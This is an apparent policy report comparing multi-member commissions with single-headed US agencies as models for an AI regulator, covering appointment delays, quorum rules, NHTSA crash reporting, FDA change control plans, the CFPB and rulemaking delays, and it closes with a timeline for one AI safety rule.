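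A new president can usually name a new chair at once but may wait much longer for a majority. Devins and Lewis studied appointments to about a dozen commissions from Warren Harding's presidency in the 1920s to George W. Bush's. Presidents who succeeded someone from their own party had a party majority within one or two months on average, while those who took over from the other party needed 13 or 14 months. Devins and Lewis had expected presidents to gain control quickly because so many members leave early.

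The wait has also grown. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, who each replaced a president from the other party, needed about 20 months on average, more than a third of a four-year term.

Devins and Lewis found several causes. Departing presidents tend to give allies the seats with the most time left. After the presidency changed parties, commissioners from the new president's party left about 11 months before their terms ended, on average, compared with about four months for those from the new opposition. The new president therefore had to fill seats just to keep the party's existing numbers. The Senate had also become slower to confirm nominees as the parties moved further apart.

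During this wait a commission may still act, but the previous president's majority decides what it does. If the commission is tied, it can pass only what both sides accept. With an AI regulator in that position, developers would probably release several generations of models before the new president's appointees could change a disputed safety rule. Devins and Lewis collected their figures when presidents generally could not dismiss commissioners over policy. The Supreme Court allowed such dismissals at the Federal Trade Commission in 2026, and a president who can make them can gain a majority much sooner.

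Limits on how many commissioners can belong to one party may shorten a new president's wait for a majority. Without them, a president could fill all five seats with allies, and a successor from the other party would have to replace three of them. With a limit of three, the successor inherits some members of their own party and may need only one seat to change hands. For this reason, Feinstein and Hemel argue that the limits threaten a sitting president less than their critics think.

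### Do opposition commissioners really disagree with the president?

A president could defeat the purpose of a party limit by appointing a Republican who thinks like a Democrat, or the reverse. A 1976 report for a Senate committee criticized presidents of both parties for doing this. Feinstein and Hemel tested the claim on 578 presidential appointees to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. They estimated each appointee's politics from campaign donations, on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative).

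The average political gap between appointees from the president's party and those from the other party was 0.80 under Jimmy Carter and 1.92 under Barack Obama. The Carter figure is uncertain because it is based on only 20 people, but the gap under Ronald Reagan, based on 94, was almost the same at 0.80. From 2000 to 2014, Democrats appointed by Republican presidents had nearly the same politics as Democrats appointed by Democratic presidents, and the same was true of Republicans.

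Feinstein and Hemel think the main cause is that liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats have become rare, so presidents cannot easily find any to appoint. They did not find that the gap was widest when the opposition controlled the Senate, as it should have been if opposition senators were forcing presidents to accept real opponents.

Donations are an imperfect measure, and Feinstein and Hemel could not find scores for a fifth of the appointees. But their evidence is consistent with a study they cite by Daniel Ho, which found that FCC commissioners' party affiliation strongly predicted their votes, even after accounting for which president had appointed them.

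Party limits put real opponents on a commission, but those opponents can rarely stop a united majority. Devins and Lewis concluded that presidents had more influence over commissions than ever once their party held most of the seats, because commissioners had become more loyal to their parties. They later surveyed 554 political appointees and 4,776 senior career officials and found that party limits, staggered terms and removal protection neither kept presidents from controlling agencies nor made them more expert (Devins and Lewis 2023, *Cornell Law Review*). Devins (2026) goes further in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies*, arguing that ordinary politics matters more than an agency's statutory design or the Supreme Court's rulings on dismissal.

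### Evidence on speed itself

None of these studies measured how long commissions take to make rules or compared them with agencies that have a single head. Feinstein and Hemel state that they studied who sits on commissions, not how well commissions work. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether a commission with a majority for the president's party is faster than a single administrator, and most of the argument rests on individual cases like the FCC's.

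Devins and Lewis found that Congress tends to create commissions when it distrusts the president, so a simple comparison of averages would not settle the question. In 1971 Richard Nixon proposed a consumer safety agency inside an existing department. Democrats in Congress worried about Nixon's ties to business and instead created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose members serve staggered seven-year terms. If commissions get more of the subjects on which the parties already disagree, they could look slow even if the number of members made no difference.

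Counts of rules are also a poor guide to how fast a commission acts. Carr (2026) reported in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that the FCC had removed about 1,274 rule provisions in a year, but many were obsolete. The FCC's December 2025 announcement mentions rules on telegraphs and phone booths.

### Commissions with missing members

In 2025 President Trump dismissed Democratic members of several commissions. The effect on each commission's work depended largely on its quorum rule. In March he dismissed both Democrats at the Federal Trade Commission. The Republicans could continue making decisions because a majority of the members in office is enough for a quorum there, but no opposition commissioner remained to write a dissent or warn Congress.

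The dismissal of one Democrat in January 2025 left the National Labor Relations Board with two members, one fewer than the law requires to decide cases. Staff continued to investigate complaints and run union elections, but the board could not issue decisions until the Senate confirmed two new members that December, except during brief periods when courts reinstated the dismissed member.

The FCC also fell one member short of its three-member quorum for about two weeks in June 2025, after two commissioners left. By December it had two Republicans and one Democrat, Gomez. The Republicans could outvote her, but if she had resigned, the commission would have lacked the quorum it needed to vote.

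A chair can avoid some votes by leaving decisions to the staff. In 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau, the office that handles broadcasting, approved the sale of the television company TEGNA to its competitor Nexstar. Opponents argued in court that the commissioners should have decided such a large case themselves. Commissioner Gomez wrote a dissent, but the bureau refused to attach it to the decision, according to the Vermont Association of Broadcasters' *This Week at the FCC*. Commissioners do not normally dissent from staff decisions, because they expect to vote on important matters.

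Stations must sell airtime to candidates at their lowest rate shortly before an election. In March 2026, the same bureau issued a notice that extended this rate to ads by political parties and joint fundraising committees if a federal candidate had authorised them. Broadcast Law Blog's *Political Broadcasting* explains that Republicans had asked for the change and that a group of Democratic candidates challenged it. In October, the Supreme Court decided that the commissioners needed time to review the notice before any court could consider whether it was lawful. That ended the challenge for the 2026 election, although the commissioners had not yet voted on the notice.

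Letting staff make decisions can make a commission almost as fast as an agency with one head, but opposition members lose their chance to vote. In the TEGNA case, they also lost the chance to publish a dissent with the decision. A law creating an AI commission would need to specify which decisions staff may make alone. Staff could reasonably order a developer to hand over test results without a vote. If they could also approve the release of a new frontier model, the seats reserved for the other party would matter much less.

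## Are agencies led by one administrator quicker?

An agency with one head does not need to hold a vote, so it can issue an order as soon as that person approves it. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, starting ten days after they received the order. Other work at agencies with one head has taken years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took more than five years to settle how makers of medical AI may update their products. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects borrowers and bank customers, issued its first major mortgage rules two and a half years after Congress created it.

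### The case for one head

In 1788, Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for giving power to one person when he defended the American presidency against the idea of an executive council. He thought one person would decide faster than a group. He also thought that when several people share a decision, the public cannot tell whom to blame for a bad one.

A single administrator could have approved the Federal Communications Commission's draft on AI in political ads on the first day, instead of waiting 49 days for a vote. And if a single administrator ignores a known danger, nobody else at the top of the agency shares the responsibility.

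A single head also gives a new president control sooner. A president who takes over from the other party may wait more than a year for a majority on a commission. At an agency with one head, the president has to replace only one person, and can usually appoint an acting head while the Senate considers a permanent one. Federal law generally limits acting heads to 210 days, with extensions while a nomination is pending. It doesn't provide for acting members on most commissions, which is one reason the Federal Election Commission could go without a quorum for so long.

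An acting head can make important decisions. NHTSA, for example, issued its crash-reporting order while Steven Cliff was acting administrator. But an acting head who expects to leave within months has less reason to start a rule that will take years, and companies have less reason to think the agency's policy will last.

Several things can cancel the time saved by not voting. A single administrator still has to collect and answer public comments, and the White House reviews the most important rules before the agency can publish them. The agency also depends heavily on one person's priorities, because no colleague can propose a rule or publish a dissent if the administrator has no interest in a problem. A commission's chair can usually keep a subject off the agenda too, which narrows this difference between the two designs.

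### NHTSA's crash-reporting order

Before 2021, NHTSA had little information about crashes involving automated vehicles. Its system collected reports every three months, covered deaths only if someone had alleged a defect, and did not identify which vehicles had automated features.

The agency could fix this without a new law because Congress had already allowed it to require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions" by order, as NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) explains. NHTSA used that power on 29 June 2021. It sent the order to each company it named, instead of proposing a rule for the whole industry and waiting for comments. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021) reported that the order covered both manufacturers and operators.

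The order covers two kinds of technology. "Level 2" driver assistance systems can both steer and control speed, but the driver must pay attention constantly. Automated driving systems are designed to do all the driving, at least in some conditions. A company must report a serious enough crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

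NHTSA has amended the order three times, in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The 2023 version included some changes that companies had asked for, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The 2025 amendment eased the requirements further, as NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes.

| Event | Deadline in the 2023 version | Deadline in the 2025 version |
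|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days |
| Crash involving a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days, if a vehicle struck the person |
| Air bag deployment, with none of the above | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Five days | Five days for automated driving; no report for driver assistance |
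| Any other crash during automated driving | Monthly | Monthly, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
| No crash or new information that month | A report confirming this | No report |

NHTSA said it dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, even though the agency often did not follow up for several days. It added that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly serious crash. NHTSA estimates that the amended order will take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

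NHTSA issued the amendment to the order on 24 April 2025, and it took effect 53 days later. Sidley Austin's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports that some observers had expected the new administration to repeal the order altogether. The amendment kept the duty to report but changed the details, which is roughly what an AI regulator would want from a rule about a changing technology. But the agency could have used the same quick procedure to weaken the duty much more.

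Even this order involves some public comment, because NHTSA must periodically seek comments and get approval from the White House budget office to keep collecting the reports. In March 2026 it asked for comments on a three-year extension and received 14. Most supported the extension and suggested changes, but NHTSA left the order unchanged.

NHTSA uses the reports to look for patterns that suggest a defect and then decide which crashes to investigate. It calls them a primary source of information about possible defects in these systems. It expects about 9,600 reports a year, including updates, from about 110 companies.

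In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of the self-driving company Avride after identifying 16 crashes. Some of Avride's vehicles had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles or failed to stop for stationary ones. On 20 August, 106 days after the investigation began, the agency received a recall notice covering 223 vehicles, and Avride was to update their software by the end of the month. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* does not trace the 16 crashes to the order, so the case is clearer evidence of how quickly NHTSA can act on crash information than of where the agency got it.

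Reporters also use the data. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal US crashes in which one of Tesla's driving systems was reportedly on. They also questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted records. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the system's version, whether the vehicle was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

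The reports cannot show which company's vehicles are safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. A manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may also report more crashes than one that learns about them only when a customer complains. An order requiring reports of AI incidents would have the same problem, because a developer that monitors its users closely would find and report more misuse than one that does not.

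The order requires companies to report crashes, but it does not set rules for how an automated vehicle should drive. The Trump administration was still developing such rules in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). That month, NHTSA's head told companies to fix a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles, Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported. An agency head can issue such a warning quickly, but it does not create a new legal standard.

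NHTSA also tends to examine vehicles after they are in use, because manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal standards. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification the same day to find out how far the company had relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to the car, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the Department of Transportation had proposed in June to remove the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. NHTSA could start the audit immediately, but it needed a rulemaking to change the standard.

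### Agreeing changes to medical AI in advance

The FDA has more control over when a product reaches the market. The maker of a new medical device often needs the agency's permission to sell it, and may need permission again before changing it significantly. This is awkward for makers of AI software, who may want to retrain it every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve some of those changes in advance.

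Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, and Ballard Spahr (2025) describe how it works:

1. The maker lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their effects.
2. The FDA reviews this plan together with the application to sell the device.
3. If the FDA approves, the plan becomes part of the device's authorised description.
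4. The maker can then release the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed steps for data, training, testing, labelling and security.
5. The maker must apply again for any change that is outside the plan or fails its tests.

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible strokes on brain scans and expects to retrain it every year on scans from more hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many strokes as before in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms. The company can release only versions that pass. It needs a new application if it wants the software to look for tumours too, because the plan covered only strokes.

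Predetermined change control plans took years to become routine. The FDA proposed them publicly in April 2019 and accepted an early one in February 2020, for software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress wrote the plans into law in December 2022. The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and final guidance on 4 December 2024, five years and eight months after its first proposal. It issued an updated version on 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025). The current text is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

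This was slow for a nonbinding document. The text also changed fairly little in the 20 months between the draft and the final version. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) and King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* both describe the two versions as largely consistent. An acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, led the FDA for more than a year of the longer period, but that alone cannot explain the delay, since the agency had a permanent commissioner throughout those 20 months. The FDA took much longer to issue advice for a whole industry than to accept a plan for one product, which it did within a year of proposing the idea.

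A regulator of frontier AI could use the same method by agreeing with a developer in advance which safety tests an updated model must pass. The developer could then release an update that passed without waiting for another review. This would work best for small updates to a model the agency had already examined. It would be riskier for a new and more capable model, because the agreed tests cannot cover a dangerous ability nobody anticipated.

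The method also depends on the FDA's power to keep products off the market. If an AI agency could not refuse a release, developers would have little reason to negotiate a plan with it. The AI Now Institute, a research group, considers the FDA's power critical to its effectiveness and finds no equivalent for AI as a whole. Congress would have to decide what counts as putting a model on the market, because a company might develop a model and use it only internally, or buy one from another company and adapt it.

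### Starting a new agency

NHTSA and the FDA were decades old when they took on these problems. A government that creates a new AI agency would face a delay more like the one at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congress created the bureau in July 2010, after the financial crisis, and it opened a year later. It issued its first major mortgage rules in January 2013, including one requiring lenders to check that borrowers can repay their loans. That requirement took effect in January 2014, three and a half years after the founding law.

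Having a single director caused some of the bureau's early trouble. It opened without a director because the senators who wanted a board blocked President Obama's nominee, Richard Cordray. With the post empty for its first six months, the bureau could supervise large banks but could not use its new powers over companies such as payday lenders. Obama appointed Cordray in January 2012 while the Senate was away, and the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013.

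AI can change a lot in two and a half years. The rise in FrontierMath scores took less than half that long, and a new agency might not have hired its staff by then. Congress could shorten the wait by writing the first duties into the law itself, or by having an existing agency enforce them until the new one is ready.

The bureau's later history shows that one person can also halt an agency's work. In 2025 President Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, its acting head. *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (Sweet, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the bureau had been "largely inoperable" since Trump's return, and that much of what it did was undo its earlier work.

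The administration tried to cut up to 90% of the bureau's employees, but a federal judge temporarily blocked the dismissals in March 2025. A year later, the Justice Department submitted a plan to cut about two-thirds. In June 2026 an appeals court stopped the administration from carrying out that plan immediately, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026), and sent it back for the judge to review first, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

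Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* that the bureau and its staff union agreed in July to freeze the layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director, and that the judge approved the agreement. Wolak (2026) noted in *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure* that Vought's authority would end on 1 August. Meanwhile, states were expanding their own enforcement, and lenders wanted to know what the bureau expected of them.

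President Trump's nominee for director, Brian Johnson, was the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term and had since become an executive at the bank Capital One. On 17 September a Senate committee approved the nomination 13–11, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). Democrats objected that Johnson was too close to the industry. The administration said it had paused its plans for mass dismissals so that Johnson could consider whether to proceed.

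A commission might have slowed the bureau's decline, because members from the other party could have objected publicly and the president would have needed a majority to agree. The dismissals at the Federal Trade Commission show that a commission would not necessarily have prevented the decline. A single administrator can reverse a policy even more easily. The Commerce Department, for example, dropped a new export rule on AI chips within months of issuing it.

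### How much does leadership explain?

These cases cannot isolate the effect of having one head. NHTSA could demand crash reports under an old law, the FDA was changing how it reviews products, and the CFPB had to hire staff and find offices. Their funding sources differ too. NHTSA depends on Congress for money, the FDA also collects fees from companies, and the CFPB draws its funds from the Federal Reserve. A medical regulator may also have good reasons to take longer than a road-safety agency that is only asking for information.

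The mortgage rule comes closest to a direct comparison, because two differently led bodies worked on it. The Federal Reserve Board, which has seven seats, published the proposal in spring 2011. The CFPB then took over and finished the rule. But Congress had set a deadline of 21 January 2013, after which the law's own mortgage requirements would have taken effect without the agency's details. The bureau issued its rule 11 days before that date, so the deadline may have sped up the work more than having a single director did.

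Comparing different tasks at one agency avoids some of these problems. NHTSA, which had a single head throughout, imposed a reporting duty within days of issuing its order but was still developing standards for automated driving five years later. The five-member Federal Communications Commission also acted quickly on AI voices but never finished its rule on political ads. Both agencies moved quickly when an existing law covered the problem. Giving an AI regulator clear legal power to demand incident reports would probably save more time than replacing five commissioners with one administrator.

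## How much of the delay comes from procedure rather than from who leads the agency?

Many legal scholars blame most of the delay on procedure, which is much the same whether a single administrator or a commission leads the agency. They say American rulemaking has "ossified", or become too rigid for agencies to act in a reasonable time. Thomas McGarity, a law professor, popularized the argument in a 1992 article.

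The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which created notice-and-comment rulemaking, requires fairly little of an agency, such as a "concise general" statement of reasons with the final rule. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) describes how critics think this procedure grew. Courts developed "hard look" review, in which judges cancel a rule if the agency did not deal with the important evidence and objections. Presidents told agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules and to send drafts to the White House. Congress required agencies to study paperwork and the effects on small businesses.

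Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, mainly blames the courts for the delay. Judges can reject a final rule if it departs too far from the proposal, or if the proposal left out data the agency relied on. Staff therefore try to finish nearly all the work before they publish anything, and the proposal for a major rule can run to hundreds of pages.

### What the timing studies measured

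The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to measure this early work in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). It randomly selected 16 important rules that four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years on average, ranging from eight months to nearly 14 years. The table gives averages calculated from GAO's figures for each rule.

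| Agency (four rules each) | Leadership | Years before the proposal | Years from proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Five-member commission | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Department of Transportation | Single administrators | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Single administrator | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Food and Drug Administration | Single commissioner | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |

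The SEC, the only commission in the group, was by far the fastest, although advocates of single-headed agencies would expect a commission to be slower. But the SEC was exempt from White House review at the time, and its rules covered matters like online shareholder forums. The EPA, by contrast, was writing rules on germs and chemical by-products in drinking water, and spent more than $13 million on experts, meetings and analysis for a group of seven related rules. Sixteen rules are also too few to represent the whole government, and GAO had to rely on the agencies' own estimates of when they started work on each rule.

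Agencies with the same kind of leadership can also work at very different speeds. *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that the agency in charge of Medicare took just over a year to complete its median rule. Four rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, took an average of a decade each from proposal to completion. Both agencies have a single head. Industry almost always strongly opposes OSHA's rules, and the agency proceeds slowly because it expects this opposition.

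Yackee and Yackee tested the ossification thesis on a much larger sample of more than 2,700 rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. They compared proposals from before 1976, when rulemaking was supposedly still easy, with later ones. The department finished about 90% of the earlier proposals within a year, but only 65% of the later ones. It took about two years to finish 90% of the later group.

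Rulemaking clearly slowed, but less than the thesis predicts. McGarity suggested that an average rule might take five years, but fewer than 1% of the Interior Department's rules took that long. The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period and abandoned almost the same share of its proposals as before.

Some of the extra time probably improved the rules, or at least the explanations. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because staff had begun to answer comments properly. In a 1959 rule, the agency stated only that it had considered all relevant matters, without naming any.

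*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), an earlier study of all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, reached a similar conclusion. It even found that procedural requirements might speed rules up at first, although this effect could fade or reverse as proposals grew older.

The Interior study measured time from the publication of a proposal, so it missed all the time spent before that. It also left withdrawn proposals out of the timing, and it could not count rules that officials never proposed because they expected to lose in court. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge these limits, each of which could make rulemaking look easier than it is.

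Pierce argues that they tested the wrong rules. In his view, ossification affects only about 100 rules a year, the controversial ones with large economic effects, and these are hard to detect in a sample full of routine rules. He cites a study by Wendy Wagner and colleagues of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Those rules took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. GAO's four EPA rules show the same split. Pierce applies that ratio to the Interior Department and estimates that most of its rules took six to eight years in total. The estimate is doubtful, because a routine rule for a national park probably needs much less preparation than a limit on a toxic chemical.

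Pierce also cites the board Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers exploding. Congress imposed almost no procedures on the board and gave courts no power to review its decisions. Pierce considers it a success because it had taken the necessary measures within five years, but five years would still be very slow for AI.

It is harder to show which requirement causes the delay. Cary Coglianese, reviewing the debate in Jotwell, mentions a study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and the time a rule took. Another study, of 71 cases in which judges had sent rules back to agencies, found that most agencies still achieved their aims. Pierce concedes that nobody has systematically studied a large sample of the most important rules.

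An AI safety rule would probably be one of those Pierce is worried about. The White House treats a rule as economically significant if it affects the economy by $100 million or more in a year, and delaying one frontier model could easily cost that much. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites Public Citizen's estimate that such rules take about two and a half years from their first appearance on an agency's public agenda. At the EPA they took almost four years. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that they took 4.4 years on average if the agency first published an advance notice asking for ideas.

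Congress also affects how soon an agency begins writing a rule. Haeder and Yackee, in *Handmaidens of the legislature*, studied the time between a law and the first draft rule under it, and found that agencies sometimes never act. According to The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020), the median wait at the Interior Department was just over a year when Congress expressly ordered a rule, but many years when it only granted broad authority to make rules.

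### Do deadlines help?

Congress can also set the agency a deadline. Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell found in *Deadlines in administrative law* that deadlines speed agencies up only modestly. They also take staff away from work that has no deadline.

*Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) cites figures showing that about 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline, and that agencies finished 386 days late on average, or 508 days late for significant rules. Agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines between 1995 and 2014, over half of those Congress had set (Sylvester, 2024). The proposed FRONTIER Act would give an agency 180 days to issue a rule. With an average overrun, the rule would take about a year and a half.

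Agencies can miss deadlines so often because the penalty is light. People harmed by the delay can sue, but the court usually just orders the agency to act by a new date. Wu suggests that courts instead reward an agency for issuing a rule on time by reviewing that rule less strictly. This could help an understaffed AI regulator that shares Congress's aims. It would be a poor choice for an agency whose leaders oppose the law, because they could issue a weak rule on time and avoid close review.

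Politics also affects how long rules take. *A Race for the Regs* found that agencies finish rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and faster still if there is a deadline. O'Connell (2008) found that presidents start fewer rules in their first year than later, probably because they are still choosing agency leaders and those leaders are still learning the job. She also reports that rules take longer if control of Congress changes after the proposal. This would apply to an AI rule proposed in late 2026, because the Senate changes hands early in 2027.

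### White House review now covers commissions too

Since 1981, presidents have had the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget, review important draft rules. OIRA reviews a rule twice, before the agency proposes it and before the agency issues the final version, and generally has 90 days to finish a review. A typical review takes 60 days, though some last 120 or longer, according to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*.

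OIRA can also hold a draft well past the time limit for its review. *The Lost World of Administrative Law* (Farber and O'Connell, 2014) describes how it held the FDA's food safety proposals for a year and released them only after removing some testing and monitoring requirements. By then the FDA was a year past the deadline Congress had set. OIRA's reviews often lead to changes. It reviewed 12 of the rules in GAO's sample, and ten of them changed as a result, five in the text of the rule itself.

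Until 2025, commissions like the SEC did not have to send their rules to OIRA. That February, President Trump ordered "so-called independent agencies" to submit all significant proposed and final rules before publication (Federal Register, 2025). The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy but not its supervision of banks (RegReport, *Trump, in executive order, asserts control over all agencies*, 2025).

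OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) put the change into practice. Orrick's *OMB issues guidance for implementing executive order on agency accountability* reports that OMB issued it on 17 April. From 21 April, agencies had to ask OIRA whether their planned rules counted as significant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now has to do this for guidance as well as rules, according to McGuire, who tracks for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance how the requirement affects the commission's schedule.

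An AI commission set up today would therefore have to win a vote among its members and then wait for the White House, unless the president or Congress exempted it. So the SEC's speed in GAO's study is no longer a reliable guide to how fast a new commission could work.

### The quicker routes and what they cost

An agency can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect first and collects comments afterwards. To do so, it must show "good cause", meaning that taking comments first would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) describes agencies using such exceptions to save time. However, a court can strike down the whole rule if it sees no emergency. An AI agency would have a good case if a new model turned out to be unexpectedly good at hacking into power stations, but a weak one if developers had been publishing warnings about that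 ability for two years.

Deadlines can make it legally safer for agencies to skip the comment stage. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies under a deadline were more likely to use interim final rules, and that many courts excused them for skipping steps. But agencies still need time to write a rule when they skip the comment stage. In GAO's 2009 sample, the FDA took 11 months to write one proposal and its final version, which it published on the same day.

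Guidance, including interpretive rules, creates no new duties, so a company can ignore it if it is willing to risk a dispute with the agency. It can also be slow, as the FDA's work on medical AI showed. OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) counts significant guidance that imposes costs as a regulatory action under President Trump's deregulation order, just like a costly rule, which removes some of guidance's remaining advantage over rules.

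Adjudication means deciding a case about one company and letting others learn from the result. Suppose a law already required developers to take reasonable care before releasing a model. The agency could bring a case against a developer that had done no security tests, and other developers would learn from the decision that they should do them. The agency would not need a new rule, but it would need a suspected violation, which may come only after someone has been harmed. Other developers would also have no chance to comment on a decision that affects them.

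An agency can save drafting time by requiring companies to follow a technical standard that an outside body has already written. Federal law encourages agencies to use such standards. However, a rule normally adopts one edition of a standard, so the agency needs another rulemaking to adopt the next. The experts who write AI standards are also likely to work for the companies that will have to follow them.

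Congress can write emergency powers into the law. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, recommends this for a future AI commission. He accepts that a commission could rely on the good-cause exception to deal with an imminent or catastrophic threat, but thinks explicit authority would be better. He would probably keep court review.

OSHA's experience shows that even explicit emergency powers have limits. Congress lets OSHA issue an emergency standard without first taking public comments if workers are in grave danger. In November 2021 it used this power to require large employers to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested weekly. The Supreme Court blocked the standard 69 days after publication, ruling that Congress had given OSHA power over workplace dangers, not over public health in general.

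### Can an AI agency rely on broad wording?

The OSHA case is an example of the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides something of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine again in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), ruling that the EPA's general authority to regulate power-plant emissions did not let it push electricity companies from coal to cleaner sources.

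If an AI agency relied on a general power over unsafe products to require a licence for every frontier model, a court could easily conclude that Congress should have made that decision itself. A duty to report test results would be legally safer because it would change much less about how the industry works.

For less important questions, the more relevant ruling is *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which overturned the *Chevron* doctrine. Judges now decide for themselves what an unclear law means, though they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

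Suppose Congress required safety tests before a developer "deploys" a model, without defining the word. An agency might decide that using the model inside the company to write software counts as deploying it. Under *Chevron*, a court would probably have upheld that reading if it was reasonable, and the agency could later have changed it as companies changed how they worked. Now a court would choose the best reading, and the agency would be bound by it until Congress amended the law.

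Interpretive rulings have become less secure too. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that trial judges do not have to follow the Federal Communications Commission's readings of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A judge could now disagree with the commission's 2024 ruling on AI voices, though the Act's reference to an "artificial" voice makes that unlikely.

Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so explicitly. For example, a law could tell the agency to define "dangerous capability" and update the definition every year. Courts would then check whether the agency had stayed within its authority and explained its choice, not whether they would have chosen the same definition.

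Broad wording has advantages for AI because detailed rules, though easier to enforce, can soon go out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with high-level principles, such as a duty to develop frontier models safely, and adding detailed rules as regulators learn more. An AI law could combine broad and precise wording by specifying the agency's powers, including any power to license models or stop a release, and expressly letting the agency choose the tests.

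It is uncertain how much *Loper Bright* will change results in court. Stiglitz (2026) compared agencies' records in court under different deference rules over a long period in *Deference Realities*, and considers it possible that the rules don't affect who wins. Even so, lawyers who expect a tougher court may spend longer preparing a rule.

### A timeline for one AI safety rule

Suppose an agency wants to require developers to test every new frontier model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks and to report the results before release. The agency already has staff and clear legal authority. The table estimates how long it would take to issue this requirement as an ordinary rule and as an interim final rule.

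The estimate uses the average times for the four Department of Transportation rules in GAO's study because they fall in the middle of the range. It allows 60 days for each White House review and 17 days between approval and publication, the average that the Cato Institute found for major rules. The 60 days for comments and the year in court are assumptions. Major rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, but an agency with good cause can skip that wait.

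| Step | Ordinary rule | Interim final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the rule and analyse its costs | 470 days | 470 days |
| White House review | 60 days | 60 days |
| Wait for publication | 17 days | 17 days |
| Take comments | 60 days | After the rule takes effect |
| Answer comments and revise | 515 days | After the rule takes effect |
| Second White House review | 60 days | Only for a later permanent rule |
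| Wait for publication | 17 days | Only for a later permanent rule |
| Wait for the rule to take effect | 60 days | None |
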